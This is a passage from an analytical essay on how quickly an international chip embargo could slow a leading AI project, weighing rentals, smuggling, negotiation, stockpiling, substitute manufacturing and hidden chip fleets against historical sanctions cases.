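But those other customers could undermine the cutoff by renting computing power to the project, so the rules would have to cover rentals from the start. The United States took four years to cover rentals in its rules on China.

Large AI data centres are also easier to find than missile factories or smugglers' warehouses, because they need as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. But finding a target does little to shorten the delay unless the sender can act on the information. US officials suspected Megaspeed for months before they restricted it. In the Iranian blockade, by contrast, the navy could stop a ship it had found. Similarly, a sender able to cut a data centre's electricity could stop the chips already installed.

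Small stores of chips are harder to find. Nanos and colleagues estimate that 750,000 to a million restricted chips have reached China, and an American company's customer records would not show where most of them went. CNAS (2025) had already warned that smuggling was eroding the American lead. Plan A aims to trace 98.5% of all chips, which might therefore require China to report chips it obtained illegally. China would have a reason to cooperate under the plan but not under an embargo.

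Higher stakes might also lead governments to act faster, as they did over Iraq in 1990 and Russia's reserves in 2022, though they moved more slowly on Russian oil. A coalition that feared an AI project would have to give up whatever it was buying from that project, perhaps including AI that its own companies relied on. This loss would be greater if the project had become more useful.

Those fast decisions also followed highly visible invasions. An AI project might pull ahead without such a visible event. The evidence would be test results, staff reports and internal measurements, much of which the company could keep secret, as Anthropic did with METR's findings. Governments could spend months arguing about whether the emergency had begun. The low estimate of four days is therefore realistic only if something dramatic happens or the coalition has agreed beforehand on what would trigger a cutoff.

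### Could it take longer?

The installed chips keep running. At the halfway point in the low estimate, the project still has 95% of the chips it had when deliveries stopped. It can use them to train new models, serve customers or look for better methods. If AI does much of the research into better methods, the cutoff may slow the project less than the earlier correction suggests. For example, if better methods halved the computing power needed every four months instead of every eight, the project would gain almost three doublings of useful computing power a year without buying chips, not far below the 3.5 it gained before the cutoff.

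Researchers disagree about how far methods can improve without more chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement worries that someone will discover a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. Another estimates that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having more computing power, in which case a cutoff would slow the research too. A third thinks that heavy restrictions on computing power could by themselves provide 15 to 30 years of delay. China's developers have stayed close to the American leaders with far less computing power, which is some evidence against the most optimistic view of chip controls. But they could copy American methods, and a project in the lead would have nobody to copy.

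The host government may protect the project, for example by negotiating an end to the cutoff. Negotiations ended or eased the cutoffs of supplies to ZTE, of magnets and of Nexperia's chips within a few months. Most of the Arab states ended their embargo on the United States after about 150 days, which is less than the 170 days after deliveries stop that the cutoff in the example needs to have its effect. If that cutoff ended after 89 days, as ZTE's did, the fleet would still be at 70% of its planned size.

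These cutoffs may have ended early partly because they hurt quickly, which gave both sides a reason to negotiate. A chip embargo would hurt more slowly, so it might last longer. But the host would have time to retaliate by withholding goods or AI services the coalition needed. It could also use force, as Japan and Iran did. The host might prefer to wait if it expected its lead in AI to bring military superiority, but it would have a reason to act early if it expected to lose that lead.

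The project may stockpile chips before the cutoff, as Huawei did, but fast growth makes this difficult. To keep its fleet doubling every six months for a year after the cutoff, a project would need spare chips equal to 3.2 times its existing fleet. Few projects could buy that many during a shortage, and leaving them unused would be very expensive. A project would gain more by installing extra chips as soon as it got them. Outsiders might then mistake its preparations for ordinary expansion and have little warning.

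An AI project might also find substitutes faster than Huawei, which waited three years for a less advanced processor, or Russia, which still relies on Western components. Unlike earlier targets, it could put millions of AI researchers to work on the problem.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this would help. Their test case was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Kokotajlo thought a company with superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers and build the machines itself in less than six months. Davidson expected many months of delay even with the suppliers' help. His reasons were that much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on offline computers, and that ASML had used many years of its suppliers' output.

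The historical cases favour Davidson's estimate, although humans did the work in those cases. Chinese engineers had ample money and government support but still could not replace these machines. Some of the delay came from building, testing and correcting physical equipment, and it is unclear how much AI could shorten that. If Kokotajlo is right, the project could begin making its own chips at about the time the embargo started to limit it. It would still need factories as well as machines, and enough output to support a fleet that had been doubling every six months.

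Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could conceivably organise that, but not in secret.

A hidden fleet of AI chips would be a more practical alternative. Plan A estimates that a government with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. At Egan's rate of progress, better methods alone would let those chips do what the whole fleet can do today after about four years (log₂(1 ÷ 0.015) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4). An intelligence explosion would probably require more than that, so the two figures are consistent. But the longer estimate depends on slowing research into better methods, which is also part of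 Plan A. An embargo on chips alone would let that research continue.
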